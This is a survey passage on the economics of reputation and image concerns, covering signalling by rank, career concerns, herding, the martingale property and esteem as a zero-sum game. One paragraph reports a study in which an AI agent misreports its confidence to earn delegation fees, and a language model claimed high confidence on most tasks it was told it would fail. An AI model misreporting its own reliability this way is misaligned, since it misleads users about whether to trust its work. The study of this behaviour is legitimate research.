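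Let r be a person's rank in generosity, from 0 for the least generous to 1 for the most. Ranks are uniformly distributed by definition. If a person of known rank r gets esteem s(r), and observers who are unsure of her rank give her the expected value of s(r), the payoff has form B with s in place of φ. The renamed type w = s(r) has density 1/s′(r), so types are more spread out where esteem rises more steeply with rank.

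Concave esteem, which Corneo calls conformist, is steepest at the bottom. People mainly want to avoid seeming worse than nearly everyone else, and the renamed density rises. Convex esteem, which he calls elitist, is steepest at the top and makes the density fall. The table shows the reputational gain from taking part when the most generous people do so:

| Share taking part | Concave, s = √r | Linear, s = r | Convex, s = r² |
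|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Bénabou and Tirole say that their result for single-peaked densities covers esteem that is first convex and then concave. This looks like a mistake, because the density 1/s′(r) rises and then falls only if s is first concave and then convex. The order they give produces a U-shaped density, for which Adriani and Sonderegger found the opposite pattern of social pressure.

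When people care about rank, the social pressure also no longer depends on the original distribution of generosity. In the earlier example, the sum of honour and stigma halved when the less generous half of the group left. With rank and a linear s, the sum stays at 0.5, because those who remain form a new ranking with its own bottom. The original distribution still determines what people get directly from the deed, so relabelling people by rank can make the direct payoff nonlinear too. Bénabou and Tirole claim only that their results on honour and stigma carry over.

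Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *Conspicuous Consumption and the Existence of Upward Sloping Demand Curves*, use the same kind of payoff for people who buy a visible good to signal their income rank. They call behaviour conformist if the good is worth more when more people own it, and snobbish if it is worth less. They find that demand can rise with price only if behaviour is conformist, because for more people to buy at a higher price, the good must become more valuable as more people own it. Marketing textbooks instead attribute such demand to snobs.

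Corneo and Jeanne show that when esteem is a quadratic function of rank, conformism corresponds to concave esteem and snobbery to convex esteem. They warn that this correspondence doesn't hold in general. Concave esteem always produces conformism, but conformism can also arise without it.

They also allow esteem to fall with rank, which would break the renaming argument. In one of their examples, society disapproves of great wealth, and esteem can peak 20% of the way down from the top. The richest person then gets the same esteem as someone 60% of the way down. Renaming would give these two people the same type, even though one is much more likely to buy the good.

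### The same weight for everyone

Bénabou and Tirole say that linearity is less restrictive than another assumption they make for tractability, that the weights on reputation don't depend on the agent's type. Under that assumption, a generous person and an ungenerous one gain equally from seeming more generous. Even when they let image concerns vary across people, they assume that these concerns are unrelated to generosity and greed.

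Whether people put equal weight on image depends on what that weight is measured against. In Vaeth's model, everyone puts the same weight on image, and effort a costs a/θ for an agent of type θ, so higher types find effort easier. Multiplying each agent's whole payoff by θ doesn't change her choices, but it makes the cost of effort equal to a for everyone and the weight on image equal to θ. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the weight is relative to the cost of contributing. Measured in money, the weights already differ, since someone who values money twice as much would pay half as much for a unit of esteem.

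*Continuous Preferences Can Cause Discontinuous Choices* (Seabright, 2004) describes a setting where the weight rises with the type. People choose whether to do something public-spirited, then pair up with others who made the same choice. Everyone wants a public-spirited partner, but public-spirited people gain more from one, perhaps because they cooperate better, so their reputations are worth more to them.

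Suppose types are uniform between 0 and 1, the deed costs 0.5, and a person of type θ gets a benefit of θ from doing it. Later she gets 3θ times her partner's expected type. This payoff is still linear in the partner's expected type, but the weight, 3θ, rises with her own type. Without payment, the 80% of people with types above 0.2 take part. With a payment of 0.6 for doing the deed, there is an equilibrium in which only the 20% with types below 0.2 take part. In that equilibrium, taking part marks a person as less public-spirited, and higher types refuse because they lose the most from being seen that way.

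This reversal couldn't happen if everyone had the same weight. More public-spirited people would then always gain more from taking part, so the participants could never be the least public-spirited. Type-dependent weights can therefore produce crowding out without Bénabou and Tirole's uncertainty about greed. However, the example has another equilibrium at the same fee, in which everyone takes part and people would think badly of anyone who refused.

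An experiment suggests that the weights can also vary in the opposite direction. In *Who Cares About Social Image?*, Friedrichsen and Engelmann (2018) first asked participants by email to choose between a fair-trade chocolate bar and a larger amount of ordinary chocolate. In the laboratory, participants then stated how much they would pay for each kind, either privately or by standing up and announcing it to the group. If everyone puts the same weight on image, an audience should raise the extra amount offered for fair trade equally among those who had chosen the fair-trade bar and those who had chosen ordinary chocolate.

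Among the 32 people who had chosen ordinary chocolate, the average premium for fair trade was −€0.06 in private and €0.10 in public. Among the 89 who had chosen fair trade, it was €0.26 in private and €0.15 in public. That fall wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for earnings earlier in the session. The two groups did differ significantly in how their premiums changed from private to public. Friedrichsen and Engelmann conclude that people who care less about fair trade itself care more about being seen to support it.

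The group that responded was small, and a curved payoff could explain the same pattern. If esteem rises steeply and then levels off, someone who already seems committed to fair trade gains little by seeming more so, even if everyone has the same weight. The experiment is evidence against equal weights combined with linear esteem, but it can't show which assumption is wrong.

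## Why average reputation stays fixed, and what follows for risk, advice and welfare

A success raises an agent's reputation and a failure lowers it, but if observers apply Bayes' rule correctly, the possible changes average out to zero. So if her payoff is linear in reputation and she knows no more than her observers, evidence about her doesn't change her payoff on average. If she knows more than they do, she can have strong reasons to seek or avoid evidence, even with a linear payoff.

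### The martingale property

Take each posterior mean, multiply it by the probability of the evidence that leads to it, and add up the results:

Σₛ P(s) E[θ|s] = Σₛ Σ_θ θ P(s) P(θ|s)

= Σ_θ θ Σₛ P(θ and s) = Σ_θ θ P(θ) = E[θ].

The second line holds because the joint probabilities of a type and each possible piece of evidence add up to the prior probability of that type. This result is called the martingale property because a martingale is a random process whose expected future value always equals its present value.

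Average reputation stays fixed only if observers are right about how likely each type is to produce each piece of evidence. So the manager who secretly worked late could raise her average reputation only until employers came to expect the late work.

The fixed average is taken over all types, so an agent who knows her own type can expect a reputation above or below it. Suppose observers think a good and a bad type equally likely, and a test identifies the type correctly 80% of the time. Passing gives a reputation of 0.8 and failing gives 0.2. A good type passes 80% of the time, so she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A bad type expects 0.32. These are second-order expectations, meaning what an agent who knows her type expects the observers' posterior mean to be. They average to 0.5, which is the observers' prior.

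If a unit of reputation is worth 10, the good type would pay up to 1.8 to let observers see a test result, and the bad type would pay up to the same amount to prevent it. An agent who doesn't know her type would pay nothing for either.

A test affects the two types more unequally when observers start out with a firm opinion. At a prior of 0.9, a good type expects a reputation of about 0.92 after the test and a bad type expects 0.75. The good type gains less than 0.02 while the bad type loses about 0.15, but there are nine times as many good types, so the total gains and losses still cancel. Good types who already have a high reputation therefore gain little from further tests.

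Letting people refuse the test may not help the bad type, because observers can treat refusal as evidence that someone is bad. If observers expect everyone to take the test and would regard anyone who refuses as bad, a bad type gets 0.32 by taking it and 0 by refusing, so she takes it.

### Projects as tests of talent

Firms often complain that their managers, especially young ones, avoid risk. Holmström found this puzzling, because a large company can easily bear the risk of a single project. It could pay the manager a fixed salary and ask her to act in its interest. He explained that her salary can't stay fixed, since rival firms will bid for a manager who seems talented. The outcome of each investment is evidence of her talent, so investing puts her future wage at risk even if her contract doesn't tie her pay to profits.

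In his first example, neither the manager nor the firm knows whether she is talented. She looks through a pool of projects that nobody else can see and proposes at most one. She must document its prospects truthfully but can keep quiet about the others.

Suppose a manager has a 0.5 prior probability of being talented, and her project succeeds 80% of the time if she is talented and 40% if she is not. The overall chance of success is 60%. A success raises her reputation to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Her average reputation after the project is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the prior.

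The table compares this project with two others that have the same overall chance of success. The last column gives the average payoff of a risk-averse manager whose utility is the square root of her reputation.

| Chance of success if talented / untalented | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Average reputation | Average payoff if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
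| 80% / 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100% / 20% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A risk-neutral manager is indifferent between all three, and between investing and doing nothing. Holmström expects her to propose whichever project the firm prefers. Even a slight preference for a quiet life would stop her from investing, but a very small share of the profits would get her to invest.

A risk-averse manager would rather not invest at all, unless the project reveals nothing about her. She can say that she found nothing worthwhile, and her superiors can't prove otherwise. Her interests hardly overlap with the firm's, because she cares how much the outcome reveals about her talent and the firm cares how much money the project makes. The money doesn't affect her reputation, and the firm has no use for information about her talent except in assigning jobs.

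### When only the manager knows the odds

In Holmström's second example, the manager is risk-neutral and still doesn't invest. The firm now has one project, which earns it 1 if it succeeds and loses it 1 if it fails. The project succeeds with probability s if the manager is talented and with probability 0.5 if she isn't. She doesn't know whether she is talented. She knows s but can't prove its value to anyone, and the firm knows only that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm wants her to invest whenever s is above 0.5.

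She works for two periods. In the second she has no career left to protect, so she does what the firm wants. Competing employers then pay her a quarter of the probability that she is talented, because her judgment is worth that much on average, so her reputation payoff is exactly linear in that probability.

Let the prior be 0.5 again, and suppose employers assume she invests whenever s is above 0.5. The projects they expect her to take then have an average s of 0.75, so a success raises her reputation to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. If she doesn't invest, it stays at 0.5.

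A manager who sees s = 0.5 knows her chance of success is 50%. Investing would give her an average reputation of 0.47, so she declines. She breaks even at s = 0.75, where the chance of success is 62.5% and her average reputation is 0.5. She therefore rejects every project with s between 0.5 and 0.75, which is half the worthwhile ones.

Employers can work out that she invests only when s is above 0.75. They then expect her projects to have an average s of 0.875, which becomes her new break-even point. The same reasoning then raises the cutoff to about 0.94, and it keeps rising until she rejects every project. Holmström shows that this is the only equilibrium. He compares it to Akerlof's market for "lemons", where buyers who can't judge quality will pay only what an average used car is worth, so the owners of good ones don't sell.

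The martingale property explains why this happens without any curvature in the payoff. Her expected reputation rises linearly with s, and its average over all the projects that employers think she takes equals the prior. A project of average quality therefore leaves her expected reputation unchanged, and anything below average reduces it. The least promising project above any cutoff is always below the average for projects above that cutoff, so taking it lowers her expected reputation.

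With these numbers, just 8% of the project's profits and losses would be enough to prevent the collapse, and she would accept about four-fifths of the worthwhile projects. Holmström suggests that superiors could instead check the odds themselves. He thinks this may be one reason firms' investment procedures are so detailed and centralised.

He also points out that the manager may know something about her own talent. If she knows that employers underrate her, her second-order expectation is above her current reputation, and she will want to take risks to prove herself.

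### Advisers who play it safe

Advisers often face the same problem, because people can see when a recommended project fails but not when an adviser fails to recommend a good one. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) study an adviser who doesn't know her own ability but does know how confident she is in each project. Her career payoff is linear in the probability that her ability is high. She also has a small stake in the project, which limits her caution.

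Suppose an adviser's confidence in a project is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 80%, and the firm wants her to recommend every project above 50%. If she does, her average confidence in the projects she recommends is 65%. Her reputation starts at 0.5. Under plausible assumptions about how much ability improves an adviser's judgment, a success raises it to 0.54 and a failure lowers it to 0.43. If she is only 50% confident in a project, recommending it gives her an expected reputation of 0.48, so she would rather not recommend it and keep 0.5.

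Lukyanov and colleagues show that the firm could correct this more cheaply by paying the adviser after a failure than by paying her a bonus for success. If a reputation of 1 is worth 100 more than a reputation of 0, an adviser with 50% confidence loses about 1.6 by recommending the project. A payment of 3.3 after either outcome would make up for this, since she thinks success and failure equally likely. But 65% of all recommended projects succeed, so the success bonus would cost the firm an average of 2.1 per recommendation, mostly for projects she would have recommended anyway. The payment after failure would cost an average of only 1.2. She would still prefer success, because she loses 11 in reputation when a project fails.

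This comparison assumes that the firm can't recover the money by cutting her basic salary. The firm also shouldn't try to remove all her excess caution, because the last few projects it would gain are barely worth having and getting her to recommend them costs a significant amount. The direction of the distortion also depends on what she knows. According to Lukyanov and colleagues, a 2015 paper by Chen shows that an adviser who knows her own ability may recommend too many risky projects instead of too few.

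A linear payoff doesn't make an adviser cautious if she has no private information about the odds. In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who can release or withhold a certificate that a project has passed her assessment. She also does routine work, for which competing employers pay her a wage that is linear in the probability that she is able. Clients who see the certificate know everything she knows about the project, so the martingale property applies to her as well as to them. If she is risk-neutral, she releases every certificate that a client would act on, because she cares about the client's gain and expects her reputation to stay the same on average. She withholds such certificates only if she is risk-averse about her income.

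Experts with better reputations may be more cautious. Suppose an adviser's reputation starts at 0.5, and would rise to 0.8 after a success or fall to 0.2 after a failure. With a linear payoff, she recommends a risky project if its chance of success is above 50%. If she starts at 0.9 and faces the same kind of test, success takes her to 0.97 and failure to 0.69. She has more to lose than to gain, so she needs a 74% chance of success. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) gives a general condition for this pattern that allows any payoff that increases with reputation.

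They attribute it partly to organisations following senior experts' advice more often, which makes the experts' failures more visible. But in their model, this increases the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the decision. Their proof also holds the reputations after success and failure fixed when the expert's cutoff changes, so it leaves out the feedback that stops all investment in Holmström's example.

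### Herding and shaded forecasts

Experts who make predictions can't always protect themselves by staying silent, but they can repeat what others have said. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys work on this problem, including an influential 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein in which experts speak one after another and able experts all see the same information.

Suppose half of all analysts are able and get information that is right 80% of the time, while the others get information no better than a coin toss. One analyst has predicted that a share price will rise. The information of a second analyst suggests that it will fall. Neither of them knows whether she is able. The two pieces of information cancel out, so the second analyst thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. If evaluators assume that both analysts are honest, her reputation will be:

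| Her prediction | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, agreeing with the first analyst | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Fall, disagreeing | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Able analysts never disagree in this example, so disagreeing with the first analyst would lower the probability that the second is able. A wrong prediction does little damage to her reputation if another analyst made the same one, because able analysts make the same mistakes. She therefore copies the first analyst. Evaluators expect her to copy, so they learn nothing about her. Her reputation stays at 0.5, and her information is lost.

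Scharfstein and Stein attributed the dishonesty mainly to this correlation between able experts, but Ottaviani and Sørensen found that it also occurs without the correlation. If able analysts' errors are independent, a correct prediction gives a reputation of 0.62 and a wrong one 0.29, whatever anyone else predicted, so an analyst predicts whatever is most likely to be right. Analysts in this example are right 65% of the time on average. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that such an analyst reports honestly only if people's initial probability of a rise is between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, she predicts the outcome people already think more likely, even when her own information points the other way.

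This also produces herding. After two honest predictions of a rise, the probability of a rise is 78%. A third analyst whose information suggests a fall still thinks a rise is 65% likely, so she predicts one too. Evaluators learn nothing from her prediction, and every later analyst is in the same position. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, find the same result for a different kind of information. In their model, an expert can convey at most two distinct messages, and even a long sequence of experts never reveals the whole truth.

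Numerical forecasts tend to move towards what people already expect. If everyone expects growth of 2% and an economist's private data point to 6%, her best forecast might be 4%. Evaluators who take her report to be her raw data will think better of her the closer it is to actual growth, so she would like to report something near 4%. Asking for her best forecast instead doesn't solve the problem. Evaluators can infer from a forecast of 4% that her data showed 6%, so she would report about 3% to make them think her data showed 4%. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, apart from special cases, experts who don't know their ability can't reveal all their information in equilibrium. These experts convey a coarser message instead, such as "high" or "low".

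Experts who know their own ability can err in the other direction. An able forecaster trusts her data more and so makes more extreme forecasts. If evaluators expect everyone to report their best forecast honestly, she has a reason to exaggerate to look able.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that competition doesn't change these results when experts have independent information and payoffs linear in observers' beliefs. Even an expert who cares about doing better than her rivals behaves as if she were alone, because her report can't change what evaluators expect to think of those rivals. Winner-take-all contests can be different. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) identifies another exception, in which the person receiving the advice selects experts instead of just forming an opinion of them. This can remove the incentive to say what that person already believes.

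*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent with a nonlinear reputation payoff. The agent reports its confidence before each task and earns a fee whenever a user delegates the task to it. The user is unsure both whether the agent is honest and how able it is. In the last period, the agent earns the full fee if its reputation reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise, so the payoff is a step. Evidence that leaves average beliefs unchanged can therefore still help an agent just below the threshold or hurt one just above it.

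Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this model. If the user believed that all reports were honest, she would blame failures on bad luck, so the agent could safely exaggerate. An agent that expects to fail may also report low confidence so that the user does the task herself and sees no failure, much as advisers protect their reputations by recommending the safe option. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance that it would succeed. The language model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This result concerns agents that earn fees and doesn't test a linear reputation payoff.

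### Esteem as a zero-sum game

The martingale property also applies to a whole population. If observers judge people correctly, the average reputation equals the average type, whatever people do. Good deeds can therefore redistribute esteem but not increase the total. Bénabou and Tirole use this to work out how much a government should pay people to do good.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, generosity v is uniform between 0 and 1, and everyone with v above 0.5 takes part. Participants have a reputation of 0.75 and abstainers 0.25. If there are 100 people and the 10 with v between 0.4 and 0.5 join in, average generosity falls to 0.7 among participants and 0.2 among abstainers. The 50 original participants and the 40 remaining abstainers lose 0.05 each, or 4.5 in total. The 10 who joined gain 0.45 each, which is also 4.5 in total.

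People who join for the sake of esteem ignore these losses. They also ignore the benefit that their good deed brings to others, which is the usual argument for a subsidy. The standard remedy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a subsidy equal to that outside benefit. Bénabou and Tirole show that the best subsidy is lower, because it should subtract the esteem that the marginal participant gains at others' expense:

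best subsidy = outside benefit − μ(honour + stigma).

With v uniform between 0 and 1, honour and stigma sum to 0.5, so the reduction is μ/2. In the example, μ is 0.6 and taking part costs 0.8. If each participant brings a benefit of 0.5 to other people, someone with generosity v should take part when v + 0.5 is more than 0.8, so the best cutoff is 0.3. The Pigouvian subsidy of 0.5 would make everyone take part, including people whose participation costs more than it is worth. Subtracting μ/2, which is 0.3, gives the best subsidy of 0.2.

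| Subsidy | Share taking part | Total benefit minus total cost, per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.200 |

In this case, the standard subsidy is worse than no subsidy. If the outside benefit were below 0.3, the government should tax the good deed. The calculation treats the subsidy as a transfer and assumes that raising the money costs nothing.

Reputation-seeking is wasteful only in that the esteem itself adds nothing overall. Without esteem or government payments, only 20% of people in the example would take part, and the benefit per head would be just 0.12. Esteem can usefully motivate people who would otherwise do too little, as career concerns did for the manager in the two-year model.

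Some writers have proposed replacing fines and other costly penalties with praise and shame. Bénabou and Tirole think this can work for heroism or great inventions, where honour grows as participation falls and partly makes up for the lost payment. They don't think it can work for crime, because weaker penalties lead to more offences, which reduce the stigma.

Charities have less reason than governments to worry about the esteem that other people lose. A charity may therefore offer donors too much, and competition between charities makes this worse. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that universities may sell the right to name buildings and professorships too cheaply.

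Charities may also compete by demanding sacrifices. Suppose half of all donors are committed (v = 1), half are lukewarm (v = 0), and each unit of reputation adds 1 to a donor's utility. If everyone simply gives money, everyone has a reputation of 0.5. A charity could invite donors to run a marathon as well, which would reduce a committed donor's utility by 0.2 and a lukewarm donor's by far more. The runners' reputations would rise to 1, a net gain of 0.3 each, while the others' would fall to 0. The gains and losses in reputation cancel, so the effort is wasted. A charity that wanted to keep both groups would have to compensate the lukewarm donors, so it wouldn't organise the race, but a rival could use one to attract only the committed donors. Bénabou and Tirole cite a newspaper report that many large American health charities were raising over a third of their income from endurance events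 in 2005.

### What publicity hides

Publishing what people do can encourage good behaviour at very little cost, but *Image Versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2017) identifies a drawback that arises even if the government has only good intentions. Governments learn what citizens value partly by watching what they do, and the more people act for the sake of their image, the less their behaviour reveals about their values.

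In the model, citizens contribute to a public good, and the government then decides how much to add. It wants to add more if the good is more valuable. Total contributions are informative about that value, because citizens give more to things they consider worthwhile. But citizens also give more when they care more about their image, and the government can't observe how the average strength of this concern varies. Publicity magnifies the effect of this variation on contributions.

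The simplest version has citizens who know the value of the good and all care equally about their image. The average contribution is then

average generosity + value of the good + xμ,

where x is the level of publicity. Suppose the value of the good has a standard deviation of 1, and μ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without publicity, the government can work out the value exactly. At x = 2, a typical change in image concern affects contributions as much as a typical change in value. If contributions are one unit higher than expected, the government should attribute only half of the surprise to the good's value.

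Suppose a unit contributed is worth 2 more to society than citizens would take into account on their own. If the government knew μ was 1, it would set x at 2 to make up the difference. If it found out μ only after choosing x, it would choose 1.6, because contributions would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. If it never found out μ, and its own spending cost as much as citizens' contributions, it would choose about 1.5 to learn more about the good's value.

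The loss of information matters most when values are changing. Ali and Bénabou quote the US Supreme Court's 2015 judgment legalising same-sex marriage, which described how couples began to live more openly, followed by public discussion and a change in attitudes. If stigma keeps people from acting on their views, lawmakers may go on enforcing a norm that most people no longer believe in. Ali and Bénabou conclude that societies whose values change quickly should generally allow more privacy.

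Governments can also poll people about their views. Ali and Bénabou reply that polls are expensive, and that people may answer strategically or hide views they find embarrassing. An anonymous poll should reduce the embarrassment, but not the strategic answers. In the example, a government that learned the good's value from other sources would go back to a publicity level of 1.6. The argument is therefore strongest for attitudes that are hard to measure except by watching what people do.

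### When gains and losses don't cancel

Bénabou and Tirole say that esteem is zero-sum only if the reputation payoff is linear and its weight is unrelated to people's generosity. Even with linear payoffs, differences in image concern can create a surplus, because people who care more about praise do more to earn it, so publicity tends to direct esteem to those who value it most. In the earlier example, where generosity and image concern each had a variance of 1, a visibility of 1 raises the average image payoff by 0.47 compared with no publicity. The extra cost of contributions that vary with the desire for praise offsets about half of this gain.

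Reputations can also be useful to the people who observe them. In the earlier version of Seabright's model, someone of type θ gets a payoff of 3θ times her partner's type. If people pair up at random, the average payoff is 0.75. If everyone whose type is above 0.2 does a good deed, and people then choose partners who made the same choice as they did, the average rises to 0.87. The good deeds help public-spirited people find each other, so the effort spent acquiring a reputation is not entirely wasted. Similarly, learning about managers can be productive if it helps firms put them in the right jobs.

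The zero-sum result fails when payoffs are curved, even if everyone has the same preferences and nobody uses the information. With the adviser's payoff of 2p − p² from *Reputation without a Control Group*, average reputation stays fixed, but any evidence that changes p lowers her average payoff by the variance of the change.

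## When reputation payoffs are curved or need more than one number

If an adviser's payoff is 2p − p², where p is her reputation, evidence about her lowers her expected payoff by the variance of her updated reputation. This is because her average reputation stays the same, while the average of its square rises by the variance. At a prior of 0.5, evidence that is right 80% of the time moves her reputation to 0.8 or 0.2, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.3², or 0.09. At a prior of 0.9, the same evidence reduces it by only 0.015, because observers change their minds less.

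Payoffs with other shapes change behaviour in other ways, and some reputations don't reduce to one number at all.

### Avoiding evidence

In *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, Lukyanov (2025) compares a risky project, whose outcome reveals information about an expert's ability, with an equally profitable safe project that reveals none. An expert who knows no more than her observers avoids the risky project if her reputation payoff is concave and prefers it if the payoff is convex. For example, with the convex payoff p², the 80% evidence raises her average payoff from 0.25 to 0.34.

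Lukyanov also argues that the curvature of the payoff determines whether experts become more cautious as their reputations rise, but this doesn't follow. The payoff 2p − p² is concave everywhere, yet the expected loss from the test falls from 0.09 to 0.015 as reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the expert becomes less cautious.

*Reputation without a Control Group* shows how strongly a concave reputation payoff can influence an adviser. The adviser warns a series of workers that their projects need unusually intensive work. A worker who uses the standard method anyway finds out whether the warning was right, and the next worker can learn the standard method by watching. Intensive work always succeeds, so using it rarely reveals whether it was necessary.

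In the paper's example, the adviser has a reputation of 0.36, and an experienced worker is about to use the standard method. The project would bring a surplus of 0.246, while the adviser would lose only 0.074 from the test. She still withholds the project, to keep the know-how from reaching the next worker. He would then have to work out the standard method himself, so he chooses intensive work, and the adviser faces few tests. If her ability is low, this protection lasts for 500 projects on average. As *Reputation without a Control Group* emphasises, the result depends on the concave payoff. With a linear payoff, she would lose nothing from tests and have no reason to withhold the project.

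Lukyanov and Vlasova show that when tests hurt an expert in this way, one who cares more about her career gives advice at a narrower range of reputations. Once she stops giving advice, observers learn nothing new about her, so she never starts again.

Caution alone doesn't prove that a payoff is concave. Lukyanov and colleagues found that an adviser who privately knows a project's odds of success can expect to lose reputation by recommending a weak project, even if her payoff is linear.

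### Grades, privacy and pay

Vaeth asks what an organisation should tell the public if it wants people to work hard for the sake of their image. In his model, a person of type θ will exert up to θ units of effort for one more unit of image payoff. The organisation can publish exact results, sort people into grades or add random noise. Anyone who refuses to take part gets the reputation of the lowest type.

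If the image payoff equals the expected type, the organisation never needs to add noise to the results it publishes. It should either publish exact results or merge neighbouring results into grades. This is because any noisy scheme in which higher types expect better reputations gives everyone the same expected image as a lottery over noiseless schemes. Average effort under the lottery is an average of the effort levels under those schemes, so at least one of them produces at least as much effort as the lottery.

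Suppose a school has equal numbers of students of types 1, 2 and 6. If it publishes exact results, it can get at most 0, 2 and 26 units of effort from them, an average of 9.33. If it asked more of the top students, they would do the middle students' work instead and accept a reputation of 2. Merging the two lower grades gives everyone in them a reputation of 1.5. The school can then get 0.5 from each of these students and 27.5 from the top ones, who will work harder because the alternative is now a reputation of 1.5 instead of 2. Average effort rises to 9.5. Merging doesn't always help, and exact results are best if, for example, types are uniform between 0 and 1.

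A concave payoff can reverse the case for publishing anything. Suppose half the population is type 9 and half is type 10, and p is the probability observers assign to type 10. The table shows the most effort per person the organisation can get.

| What the public learns | Linear payoff, p | Concave payoff, 2p − p² |
|---|---|---|
| Only who took part | 4.50 | 6.75 |
| A grade that is right 80% of the time | 4.68 | 6.12 |
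| Each person's type | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With the concave payoff, the organisation does best by revealing only who took part. Every participant then has a reputation of 0.5, which gives a payoff of 0.75, and even the lower type will make 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 units of effort to avoid a reputation of zero. Vaeth calls this full privacy, although it works only because the public can see who refused. He proves that, with two types, this scheme is best if the payoff is curved sharply enough relative to the difference between the types.

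With money, by contrast, some inequality is always worthwhile, because a small enough difference in pay creates an incentive much larger than the loss in average utility. Suppose an employer divides pay between two equally common types whose utility from an amount x is 2x − x². If it changes equal shares of 0.5 to 0.51 for the higher type and 0.49 for the lower type, the difference in utility, which provides the incentive, is 0.02, while average utility falls by only 0.0001. The incentive is 200 times the loss, and this ratio grows as the difference in pay shrinks.

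An organisation can't give only the higher type a reputation of 0.51, because observers will hold that belief only after seeing weak evidence, which the higher type produces 51% of the time and the lower type 49% of the time. Both types therefore face nearly the same gamble between 0.51 and 0.49. The average loss is again 0.0001, but the difference in their expected payoffs is only 0.0004. The ratio of that difference to the loss stays at 4 to 1 however weak the evidence is. In the example with types 9 and 10, evidence is worth releasing only if the ratio is above 18 to 1, so the organisation should release none.

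### Passing a bar

Promotions, elections and markets where the leader takes most of the business reward people for reaching a threshold. Suppose a firm promotes any manager whose probability of being talented is at least 0.6. A manager who doesn't know whether she is talented can take on a visible project, which succeeds 80% of the time if she is talented and 20% of the time if she isn't.

| Reputation before | After success | After failure | Chance of promotion without the project | With the project |
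|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 100% | 100% |

The manager just below the bar wants the project, and the one just above it doesn't. The other two are indifferent because neither outcome would move them across the bar. The manager at 0.2 would need a harder project. If one succeeded 40% of the time for talented managers and 5% for others, success would raise her reputation to 0.67, and she would have a 12% chance of succeeding and being promoted. With a linear payoff, all four managers would be indifferent between these projects and doing nothing.

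A bar also changes who works hard. The two-year career model shows this when talent and luck each have a variance of 1 and the only reward for a good reputation is a promotion worth 2. A manager whose expected talent starts exactly at the bar chooses an effort of 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 she would choose with a linear wage. One who starts 2 units above or below the bar chooses about 0.01.

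Rivera Mora (2024), in *Mechanism design with belief-dependent preferences*, studies art auctions in which bidders want others to think they value art highly. In one version, a bidder's payoff rises linearly with the valuation others expect him to have. In another, he gets a fixed reward if that expectation passes a benchmark. An auctioneer can charge bidders for the image payoff the auction gives them, so she needs to know which version applies before deciding whether to publish the bids.

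For example, suppose valuations are 0 or 10 with equal chance and the benchmark is 6. If others learn nothing, they expect a valuation of 5 and nobody gets the reward. If they learn everyone's valuation, half the bidders get it. The auctioneer could do better by grouping all the bidders with a valuation of 10 with two-thirds of those with a valuation of 0. The group's average would be 6, and 83% of bidders would get the reward. If the benchmark were 4, she should reveal nothing, because everyone would then get the reward. With the linear payoff, the average reward would be the same in all these cases.

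Rivera Mora also considers bidders who care whether others are certain about their valuations. One kind gets the reward only if everybody is sure that his valuation is above the benchmark. Another kind gets it unless everybody is sure that his valuation is below the benchmark, so he still gets it if anyone is in doubt.

The risk of dismissal can make people cautious even if a career's value is linear in reputation while it lasts. Suppose a failure ends an expert's career half the time. Starting from 0.5, the 80% evidence then gives her an average payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 she gets by avoiding it. Lukyanov applies this reasoning to registered reports, which are studies that journals accept before anyone knows the results. He predicts that they will encourage established scientists to take more risks, because their null results will count. But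 in his model, an unrecorded failure reduces the scientist's career value to zero. That describes a dismissal better than an unpublished null result, which should leave her reputation roughly unchanged.

### Wanting to look average

All the payoffs so far rise with reputation, or at least never fall. In *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994), people care about their own consumption and about status, which is highest for those whom others believe to have typical tastes. If status matters enough, many people follow a rigid standard of behaviour although their tastes differ, but nobody conforms if it matters little.

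Orzach (2026), in *Conformity Concerns*, uses a version that is easy to solve. A person with taste v chooses an action a, observers infer a taste b, and the average taste is m. Her payoff is

−(a − v)² − κE[(b − m)²],

where κ is the strength of her wish to seem average. Suppose everyone knows that m is zero. People then shade their actions towards zero, choosing a = λv, where

λ = (1 + √(1 − 4κ))/2.

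Observers allow for the shading, so they still infer everyone's taste correctly. A person with a taste of 2 chooses 1.6 if κ is 0.16 and 1.2 if κ is 0.24. Once κ is above 0.25, the formula has no solution and everyone chooses zero. This sudden change happens because the more people shade their actions, the less a person loses by copying the average person to look exactly average.

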